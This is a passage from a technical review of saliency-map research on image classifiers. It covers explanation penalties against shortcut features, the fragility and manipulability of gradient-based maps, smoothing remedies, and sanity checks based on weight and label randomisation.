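Both edits give every test image the same background, so the agar can no longer reveal the label. The ordinary network still scored 81% with one background and 50% with the other. Part of the larger drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the second background, which mixes leaf and agar. Schramowski and colleagues warn that accuracy can change just because the test data come from a different distribution. The 6-point gain is therefore a safer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point gain. The penalised network's accuracy varied much less between the two backgrounds, as one would expect if it mostly didn't rely on them. Its maps also highlighted the dark spots that the disease causes, which the ordinary network had hardly used.

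The method failed on ordinary colour versions of the same pictures. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never fully ignored the background. They point out that the successful network mainly used wavelengths that a colour image does not contain. A penalty can push a model away from a shortcut, but the input must contain other evidence the model can learn.

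Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small network, using test images whose backgrounds had a constant average colour. The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worse of the two classes from 54.8% to 68.2%. It mostly spread the errors more evenly between the classes, because average accuracy rose only from 71.3% to 72.4%, so accuracy on the better class must have fallen from about 88% to 77%.

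### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 skin-lesion images from a public archive, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. Coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The researchers trained the last layers of a large image network with their penalty on the patches. They reported two measures, AUC and F1, on all held-out images and separately on those without patches. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random malignant image a higher cancer score than a random benign one. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the malignant lesions and most of the lesions it calls malignant are malignant.

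| Test images | Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without patches | AUC | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Without patches | F1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| All | AUC | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| All | F1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The gains are small, and leaving the images with patches out of the training data worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.59 on images without patches. The input-gradient penalty did much worse than ordinary training, with an AUC of 0.75 on the same images. Rieger and colleagues take this as a sign that penalising gradients interferes with learning relevant features. But the penalty needed so much memory that they couldn't search more widely for good settings, so the comparison may be unfair.

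Neither test set is a good measure of how much the network relies on patches. If a patch simply lowered a network's cancer score by a fixed amount, the size of that amount would not affect the ranking of images without patches, or their AUC. The rise from 0.87 to 0.89 would then mean that the network had learned more about lesions, and would not measure how it treats a patch. On the full test set, patches still predict the correct answer, so a network scores higher by using them.

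The dangerous case is a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, which the archive does not contain. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, created such images by pasting patches next to 361 malignant lesions. A classifier trained in the ordinary way recognised 88.6% of the malignant lesions without the patches and 19.1% with them. When the researchers replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin, the share that the classifier correctly called benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. For benign images that never had a patch, the share was 53.7%. Patches may therefore tend to appear beside lesions that are easier to recognise as benign, which would make it harder to tell from the original images how much a classifier depends on the patches.

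Nauta and colleagues did not train with an explanation penalty, so their experiment shows how serious the shortcut is but not whether the penalty removes it. Heo and colleagues did test penalised networks on the archive, and reported the accuracy for each kind of image over three runs:

| Images | Ordinary training | Input-gradient penalty | Contextual decomposition penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
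| Benign, no patch | 55.9% | 67.1% | 72.1% |
| Benign, with patch | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Malignant, no patch | 79.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% |

Both penalties made the network classify more lesions of every kind as benign. Average accuracy across benign and malignant lesions without patches was 68% with ordinary training, 65% with the input-gradient penalty and 67% with contextual decomposition. The penalised networks were no better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones when there was no patch, and they missed more cancers. Accuracy on malignant lesions varied a lot between runs, and Heo and colleagues used a smaller network without the pretraining on other images that Rieger and colleagues used. This result therefore does not disprove the earlier gains. Neither group reports how a penalised network classifies malignant lesions with patches.

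### Why these shortcuts suit the method

The researchers knew about the grey squares, the agar and the patches before the corrective training, could mark where they were, and could penalise reliance on them without penalising reliance on the true evidence. Marking them took little effort, since one simple rule was enough for each dataset.

The skin images contain another shortcut, rulers, which the masks left out. Rieger and colleagues noticed that rulers appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, because doctors often add a ruler for scale when they diagnose cancer. Their saliency maps suggested that both the ordinary and the penalised network used the rulers, which the penalty on patches did not discourage.

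Rieger and colleagues tested a colour shortcut in which the misleading feature and the true evidence occupy the same pixels. Each pixel in the stroke of a 7, for example, carries both the misleading colour and part of the shape the network needs. They trained networks on their coloured digits and tested them with the colours inverted. Test accuracy was 0.2% with both ordinary training and the input-gradient penalty. The penalty on the contributions of single pixels reached 31.0%, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below normal accuracy on digits. The researchers acknowledge that here too there was an easier solution, converting the images to grey.

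### Choosing the penalty weight

Accuracy on held-out data that contain the shortcut is a poor way to choose the penalty weight. On held-out leaf images with the original agar, the ordinary network scored 99% and the penalised one 95%. Anyone who chose the weight by accuracy on those images would set it to zero, although the penalised network did better on both edited backgrounds. A larger validation set from the same laboratory would not help, because it would only measure more precisely how well the shortcut works there.

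Researchers have avoided this in several ways, each with a weakness. Ross and colleagues matched the size of the penalty to that of the prediction error. This needs no special data, but it cannot confirm that the model has stopped using the shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues compared saliency maps for different penalty weights and chose a weight of 20. This selects the model whose maps look most sensible to a person, so its reliability depends on how faithful the maps are. For their harder digit task, Heo and colleagues chose settings using images in which the colour pointed to a wrong digit. This tests whether the model has stopped using the shortcut, but it requires validation data in which the shortcut already fails.

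Some datasets contain a few natural examples of this kind, such as a cow on a beach among hundreds on grass. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared several correction methods when both the training and validation data had very few such examples. They found that the scarcity made the choice of model and settings unreliable. If a validation set has only five cows on beaches, a single prediction changes the accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points. They add that papers introducing new methods often use validation data with plenty of these rare cases, which makes tuning easier than in practice and makes the methods look more robust than they are.

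The skin lesion archive has no malignant images with patches, so no random split of it can show whether a given penalty weight prevents the most dangerous error, classifying a malignant lesion as benign because of a patch. To test this, someone would have to collect malignant images with patches or make them, as Nauta and colleagues did.

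## Can a saliency map change when the prediction does not?

In the sugar beet experiment, the researchers chose a penalty weight by comparing saliency maps. This makes sense only if differences between the maps reflect differences in what the models use. But some maps change when someone represents black and white with different numbers, and many more change when an image changes too slightly to see.

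### A shift that the network cancels

The zero point for pixel values is arbitrary, so one program may store an image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and another with values from −1 to 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether saliency maps depend on this choice.

Suppose a neuron in a network's first layer has weights w and bias b, so that it computes w·x + b. Now add the same vector m to every input and change the bias to b − w·m. The neuron computes

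w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is the same as before. If every first-layer neuron gets this correction, the later layers receive the same numbers as before, and the two networks give the same output for every image. Their input gradients are also the same, since the weights have not changed and the same ReLU units are active.

Gradient times input does not survive the shift. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (0, 1). The output is 1, the gradient is (2, 1), and gradient times input is (0, 1). Subtracting 1 from both features turns the input into (−1, 0), and adding 3 to the bias cancels the shift:

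2 · (−1) + 0 + 3 = 1

The gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input is now (−2, 0). All the importance has moved from x₂ to x₁, although the two models make the same prediction for every input.

Kindermans and colleagues call the property that fails here input invariance. It requires a saliency method to be sensitive to a transformation of the input only to the extent that the model is. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST digits coded from 0 to 1, and built a matching network for digits coded from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. They also tried a shift that varies across the image, adding a picture of a checkered box to every digit.

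| Saliency method | Map after subtracting 1 | Map after adding the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | Same | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Same | Same |
| Gradient times input | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different | Different |
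| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. PatternAttribution does the same but measures each contribution from a reference point estimated from the data, so the reference point shifts when the data shift. SmoothGrad passes the test if the method it averages passes, and fails otherwise.

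Kindermans and colleagues also chose a shift that would make the map for a digit show a hand-drawn cat. The cat appeared with gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and both versions of integrated gradients, while the digit remained visible in the image. To mislead a user this way, someone would have to change the network's biases as well as the images. But an ordinary change in preprocessing also changes both, so the maps can differ even when nobody intends to mislead.

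### What the baseline means

Input invariance is arguably an unfair requirement when the baseline has a meaning. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first coding but a white image in the second, where zero stands for white. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, calls the comparison unfair because the values that represent black change with the coding, while the baseline stays at zero.

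The linear example supports the objection. If x₁ and x₂ are two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the image (0, 1) has an output of 1, an all-black image has an output of 0, and an all-white image has an output of 3. Compared with the black image, the output is 1 higher because the second pixel is white, so the scores are (0, 1). Compared with the white image, it is 2 lower because the first pixel is black, so the scores are (−2, 0). These are the two maps from before, and each correctly explains the difference from the image used for comparison.

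When Tan shifted the baseline of zeros by the same amount as the data, integrated gradients gave the original map. Tan reports that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift, which conflicts with the formula. If the input and the baseline both move by m, the difference x − x′ stays the same, and so do the gradients along the line between them. The map should therefore stay the same for any shift, uniform or not, that the biases cancel exactly. The black baseline failed with the checkered box because it is a single shade, the lowest pixel value in the data, and so did not shift by the checkered pattern.

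So the formula for integrated gradients is sound, but the rule for setting its baseline may not be. Gradient times input is harder to defend because its baseline is always zero. In explanation regularisation, a penalty on gradient times input has no effect on a black square if black is coded as 0. If pixels are coded from −1 to 0, white is 0, so the penalty has no effect on a white square instead. The penalty that Ross and colleagues put on the input gradient doesn't depend on the coding.

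*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) gives the usual reason for choosing a baseline of zeros, which is that the network's score there should be near 0, as if the features were absent. Random noise can also have a score near 0, so a low score does not determine which baseline to use. With a zero baseline, as with gradient times input, pixels close to zero never appear on the map. The choice of baseline changes the map because, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes, each baseline represents a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing. Expected gradients averages over many baselines, which makes the map depend less on any one of them, but someone still has to choose which baselines to include.

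Tan's baseline is the input that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. A black image, though it may look neutral to a person, is not neutral for a classifier that separates black images from white ones. On small artificial tabular datasets in which the relevant features were known, the baselines that gave the most accurate maps were close to this maximally uncertain input. The evidence from MNIST is weaker because nobody knows the right map for a digit. Tan instead compared each map with a combination of maps from several saliency methods, which may share the same mistakes.

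### Small changes to an image

A map can also change while the network and the coding stay the same. Consider

f = max(3x₁, 3x₂)

At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 3 and the gradient is (3, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 3, but the gradient is (0, 3). Each feature has changed by only 0.01, and the map has reversed. Gradient times input also reverses. So does integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), because the larger feature stays larger along the whole line from the baseline. If someone had marked x₂ as irrelevant, a penalty on its squared gradient would be 0 at the first point and 9 at the second.

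Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such changes in trained networks. They used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and also used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. They tested the input gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. They compared maps using rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels are in the same order in both maps and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

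Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise changed the details of saliency maps but left their overall shape mostly intact. When the noise raised or lowered each pixel of an ImageNet photograph by 8 levels out of 255, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the saliency map stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. The rank correlation also fell. The change is less visible than you might expect from the low overlap. A photograph at this size has around 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The overlap also falls when a high score moves to a neighbouring pixel, which hardly alters a heatmap.

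Perturbations chosen to alter the map had a much larger effect than random noise, lowering both the rank correlation and the overlap further. They were too small for a person to notice and did not change the predicted label, but they could move the highlighted area from the main object to something else in the picture. Integrated gradients was the most stable of the three methods, and maps for CIFAR-10 were more stable than those for ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues expected the difference between datasets because their analysis of a simple network suggests that the effect grows with the number of pixels.

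The experiment required the label to stay the same but let the network's confidence change, so part of the change in a map might reflect a change in the output. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues kept all the class probabilities nearly constant, with a median change of around 0.001, and could still make a map resemble almost any target. They gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and made another map spell out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

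They tested 100 ImageNet photographs with each of six methods: the input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. All six were vulnerable, including the three that had passed both shift tests. Three other network designs gave similar results. A method can therefore satisfy input invariance and still give very different maps for two images that look alike.

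### Why curvature matters

The inputs that share an output form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. For max(3x₁, 3x₂), the inputs with an output of 3 form a right angle with its corner at (1, 1), and the two points in the example lie on either side of the corner.

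A linear model has no bends, so its gradient is the same everywhere. ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces joined at kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that approximates it:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

The larger β is, the closer the curve comes to the sharp corner of a ReLU. For a network made of softplus units, they prove that two inputs p and p₀ with the same output satisfy

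‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, λ is the largest curvature of the surface near the two inputs, and C depends on the network's weights. The distance d is measured along the surface, so it can be much longer than the straight line between two similar images. The theorem requires that the gradient never gets too close to zero in the region. It limits how much a map can change but doesn't show that the map will change that much. It also covers only the gradient method.

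One possible remedy, based on the bound, is to compute the map with a small β without changing the network. In the example, max(3x₁, 3x₂) equals 3x₂ + max(0, 3x₁ − 3x₂), so one can replace the second term with a softplus.

| | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (2.86, 0.14) | (0.14, 2.86) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (1.52, 1.48) | (1.48, 1.52) |

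Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well in practice. On the manipulated photographs, lowering β restored the original map for every method they tried. Perturbations designed to account for the smoothing also had less effect than perturbations against the unsmoothed maps.

SmoothGrad does something similar by averaging over noisy copies. For a network with one layer, the two are equivalent if the noise has a particular distribution and the number of copies is unlimited. Softplus is cheaper, since it needs one forward and one backward pass where SmoothGrad needs one of each for every copy. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, extend the analysis to arbitrary networks. They show that the SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and that the distance between the maps of two inputs is at most

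(2F/σ²) · (distance between the inputs)

where F is the largest absolute value of the model's output and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter.

### The price of a steady map

The smoothed map describes a different function from the one that makes the prediction. With β = 1, smoothing changes the example function's output at both points from 3 to about 3.68. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call this distortion an explanation gap in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. A speckled map of such a network may be accurate.

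Extreme smoothing removes all the information from a saliency map. Wang and colleagues' limit approaches 0 as the noise grows, so with enough noise every image gets nearly the same map. Max-sensitivity, a common measure of stability, would give that result a perfect score. Sarpong and Commey define it as the largest change in the map when the input moves by no more than a distance r. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports it for a network that detects AI-generated pictures. Three gradient-based methods scored between 0.91 and 1.09, and mild noise changed the ranking of pixels almost arbitrarily. Maps that were the same for every image scored a perfect 0.

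The same study measured infidelity, the squared error in using a map to predict how the output will respond to a change in the input. Integrated gradients scored 3.31, two versions of Grad-CAM scored 2.14 and 1.22, and the constant maps, which contain no information about the image, scored about 1.1 to 1.2. On that network, the gradient-based maps were unstable and also predicted the output's response less accurately than the constant maps did.

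The evidence conflicts on whether moderate smoothing makes maps less faithful. Sarpong and Commey describe a result that, under certain conditions, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity without raising infidelity, and that in practice it often lowers both. But Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable of the methods they compared and had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but more faithful.

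Part of this conflict may come from the test. Kiourti and colleagues set groups of features to a baseline value and checked whether the drop in the output matched the features' scores, which favors methods that measure contributions. SmoothGrad, like the gradient, measures sensitivity, so it can correctly give a high score to a feature already at its baseline value. Resetting that feature doesn't change the output, so the test would count the score as an error.

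### Whether the map or the model is at fault

The saliency method is still correct when the gradient of max(3x₁, 3x₂) reverses. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero because a very small change in x₂ has no effect on the output. This holds only for changes smaller than about 0.01, so it would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ doesn't matter. Raising it to 1.10 would increase the output to 3.30.

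Kiourti and colleagues argue that a saliency method can do badly on the usual stability tests because of weaknesses in the model. The network may process two images differently even if they look alike to a person. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. The researchers therefore compare maps only for images that are close together and have similar scores for the predicted class. This measure ranked the saliency methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, whereas the order changed under an older measure.

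Matching the scores is sensible but doesn't remove the problem. The two points in the example are 0.014 apart and have exactly the same output, but their gradients point in different directions. The manipulated photographs that Dombrowski and colleagues made also had nearly the same outputs as the originals. Kiourti and colleagues didn't match the scores strictly either, since they allowed them to differ by as much as 5.

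Which part is at fault may matter little to someone using the map. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look the same and both receive the label "malignant", but their maps point to different places, the doctor still doesn't know where to take the biopsy, even if each gradient is correct. Such a map can support a claim about tiny changes to one image, but not the broader claim that the model ignores a region.

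### Training networks with steadier maps

If the model's curvature causes the map to change, one can reduce that curvature during training, so that the more stable map describes the network people actually use. Wang and colleagues penalize the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. On CIFAR-10, this made the maps from every gradient-based method they tested more stable on nearly all their measures.

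Another option is adversarial training, which trains a network to keep its predictions the same when images contain small changes chosen to cause errors. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it made maps more stable under random image noise but worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs. They then added a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table gives their results for the input gradient, with lower instability scores being better.

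| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Instability relative to output | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Instability relative to output | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
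| ImageNette | Instability relative to output | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, but the score never matched that of ordinary training. The measure may also be somewhat biased against adversarial training because it divides by the change in the output. A network whose outputs barely change can therefore get a worse score even if its maps are no less stable.

The networks with steadier maps under noise also made many more mistakes, which is a more serious concern. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students, who rated their trust in the classification on a scale from 1 to 5. The students trusted the less accurate networks more, with average ratings of 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 for adversarial training with blurring, compared with 2.02 for ordinary training.

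Another approach, which takes less computation, is to train with larger steps by raising the learning rate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows that, under idealised assumptions, a higher learning rate leads training towards networks with lower curvature. In the paper's experiments, this made gradient maps more stable with almost no extra computation, while an explicit curvature penalty made training about four times slower. The benefit often did not extend to maps made from attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a transformer network draws on each part of its input. These weights are usually forced to add up to 1, and higher learning rates can let them concentrate on fewer parts of the input, so that a small change can shift them more. With that constraint removed, higher learning rates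 made the attention maps more stable too.

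## Does a saliency map depend on what the model learned?

A saliency map should change when the model loses what it has learned. Sanity checks test this by randomising the model's weights or its training labels. Adebayo and colleagues introduced both checks in 2018 and found that some popular saliency methods gave nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Such a map cannot show what the network learned, even if it looks sensible.

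For a linear model, the gradient is the weights, so changing the weights changes the map. In a deep network, the extra steps that some methods add to the gradient can hide or remove this dependence.

### Randomising the weights

The first test computes a map for a trained network, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map for the same image again. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, randomising one more layer at each step until the whole network was random. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, which shows whether a map depends on that layer.

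They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks, and smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They compared each new map with the original using four measures:

- rank correlation with the signs of the scores kept
- rank correlation of the absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of the edges in the two maps

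Real maps compared with random noise scored close to 0 on all four measures, so a value well above 0 means that two maps resemble each other.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the detailed map from guided backpropagation. Their maps did not change on any of the networks, however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, and the maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the network was trained or had completely random weights.

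Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On a photograph of a bird, their maps still showed a recognisable bird after the weights in several blocks were randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity also picked up this resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still marked the same places, but their signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, had become arbitrary.

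### Permuting the labels

The second test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained new networks until their training accuracy exceeded 95%. The networks could reach this accuracy only by memorising the training images, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

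Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed sign in many places but kept the outline of the digit. Someone looking only at one of these maps could easily mistake it for the explanation of a working classifier.

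This test checks whether the map depends specifically on what the network learned about the labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map would give no information about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

### Why the outline survives

Multiplying the gradient by the input preserves the image's outline because a pixel with the value 0 scores 0 whatever its gradient is. Suppose an image has four black pixels with the value 0 and four white pixels with the value 1. In the trained network, the gradients at the white pixels are 2, −1, 1 and −2. After randomisation they are 1, 2, −2 and −1. The rank correlation between the two maps of gradient times input is 0 if the signs are kept. It is 0.78 if the signs are ignored, even though the strongest white pixels have become the weakest. This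 resemblance comes entirely from the contrast between the black pixels, which score 0 in both maps, and the white ones.

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real images by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images that are mostly black, such as handwritten digits. Integrated gradients with a black baseline behaves similarly because it also multiplies by each pixel's distance from black.

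A convolutional network can produce outlines even without this multiplication. For example, a network might slide a two-weight filter along a row of pixels, apply a ReLU at each position and add up the results. If the pixels are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and the random weights are 2 and −1, the filter computes twice the left pixel minus the right one, which gives 1, 1, −1, 3, 3. The ReLU sets the third output, where the brightness jumps, to zero and blocks its gradient. The gradients for the middle four pixels are then 1, −1, 2 and 1. The dark and bright areas both get a score of 1, and the two pixels at the edge stand out, even though the network is untrained.

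Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a filter of 3 × 3 pixels and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that responded least to randomisation. An edge detector would draw the outline of a bird whatever the label, but a person who sees that outline with the label "bird" may take it as the reason for the label.

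### When the random map happens to be right

A saliency map may stay the same after the model's weights are randomised because the original map was already right. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a faithful map of a good classifier should highlight the digit. A random convolutional network also responds to the digit, because nothing else in the image could activate it, so the two maps can look alike even when the saliency method is not at fault. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that this confounds the weight-randomisation test, since the choice of task affects both what the trained model learns and which images researchers test it on.

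They propose averaging over several tasks in which the same image x could appear:

Σₜ P(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a network with random weights. P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. The original test corresponds to including only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the right map should differ from the map of a random network, and tried guided backpropagation on them:

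- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a network to tell the incomplete digits from the complete ones. For a complete digit, the map differed clearly from that of a random network.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy. For the same image, each network's map highlighted the object that its own task required.
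- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from one fixed group of five classes that included the espresso. After training, a network with 77% accuracy had positive scores only on the espresso. A random network and one not trained on this task had positive scores on both pictures.

The input gradient did equally well on the last two tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity checks are no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation, and may be too weak to distinguish between most methods.

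The experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but they are less convincing as a defence of its ordinary use. The researchers compared example maps by eye, the kind of comparison that had already misled people. Most image classifiers also work on photographs with one main object. If a trained network and a random one both produce a map of that object, the map is no evidence that the trained network uses the object, even if it does. A method also passes their averaged version of the test if its map responds to training on just one of the tasks. An edge detector would still fail, since its output is the same on every task.

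### What survives randomisation from the top

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) criticises the test for randomising the layers from the top down. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers detect the same patterns as before, and the strongest patterns are still likely to contribute most to the output.

Suppose the output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, where the lower layers supply h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 1. If we draw v₁ and v₂ at random from the same bell curve centred on 0, the first term is still larger in size about 94% of the time. A method that measures contributions should therefore keep highlighting whatever produced h₁, and the test would count this correct result against the method.

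Binder and colleagues also show that uninformative maps can do very well on the test. If a saliency method returned fresh random noise every time, its maps would have a correlation of about 0 with its earlier ones, which is the best possible score. The test therefore favours methods with speckled maps, such as the plain gradient, over methods with smooth ones.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the influence of speckle. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the map's complexity increases, instead of comparing the two maps for similarity. The result of this second test therefore doesn't depend on the order in which layers are randomised or on the choice of similarity measure. A method that returned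 pure noise would no longer do well, because its maps would be as complex before randomisation as after. But an increase in complexity shows only that training made the map more orderly, and an orderly map can still highlight the wrong features.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the calculation behind the map. It treats the backward pass as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability. It then measures the distance between two such sets, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no routes in common. In cascading randomisation, this distance rose almost to the level of a fully random network as soon as the first layer was randomised. Yet for a vision transformer, one of the maps computed from these routes kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original even when the whole network was random. Adding up the routes into one score per pixel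 had concealed much of the change in the calculation. The paper accepts that the map still fails the test, which is what matters to someone who sees only the map.

### What remains of the verdicts

Guided backpropagation's failure holds for ordinary images with one main object. The objection to top-down randomisation does not explain this failure, since the maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. The broader conclusion that the method ignores the model altogether does not hold. The same applies to guided Grad-CAM's failure, although Yona and Greenfeld did not test that method.

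The gradient and Grad-CAM still pass, but this means less than it seemed to in 2018. The gradient may pass partly because its maps are noisy, which makes any two of them look different. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and coarse, so its pass is harder to attribute to noise.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input show what the model learned depends on how someone uses the map. Many heatmaps show only absolute values, which for these two methods mostly trace the outline of the image. A map that shows positive and negative scores in different colours contains information about the model that the absolute values hide. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that a better measure would not settle the matter by itself, because people may judge a map by looking at it, and a change that the measure detects doesn't help them if they cannot see it.

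These results also matter for explanation regularisation. Gradient descent can lower a penalty only by changing the network's weights, so if a map highlights the same places for almost any weights, training will not move the highlighted area. Training could still lower the penalty by shrinking all the scores together, but this would not change which features the network uses. The usual penalties avoid the worst of this problem because they do not rely on guided backpropagation. Ross and colleagues penalised the input gradient, and Schramowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM's layer.

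### How the measure decides the result

Two studies from 2026 show how much the result can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights. SplitLRP, one of its saliency methods, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the rewritten network. Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, and compared the maps for several hundred photographs before and after. A lower similarity score means the map changed more.

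| Saliency method | HOG similarity | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Input gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Measured by rank correlation, the SplitLRP maps did not change after the randomisation, while the integrated gradients maps changed almost completely. But the SplitLRP maps changed slightly more when measured by SSIM. Zimmermann and Loho treat SplitLRP as insensitive, which is reasonable because two of its three similarity scores are almost exactly 1. They attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make values grow so large on the way back through the network that changes to the last layers hardly affect the map. But Binder and colleagues' objection also applies, because 13 of the 16 layers kept their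 trained weights.

The input gradient, which passed in 2018, has a higher rank correlation here than integrated gradients. A likely reason is that this version of the input gradient takes absolute values. The other two methods keep the signs, and once those become random, the correlation quickly drops close to zero.

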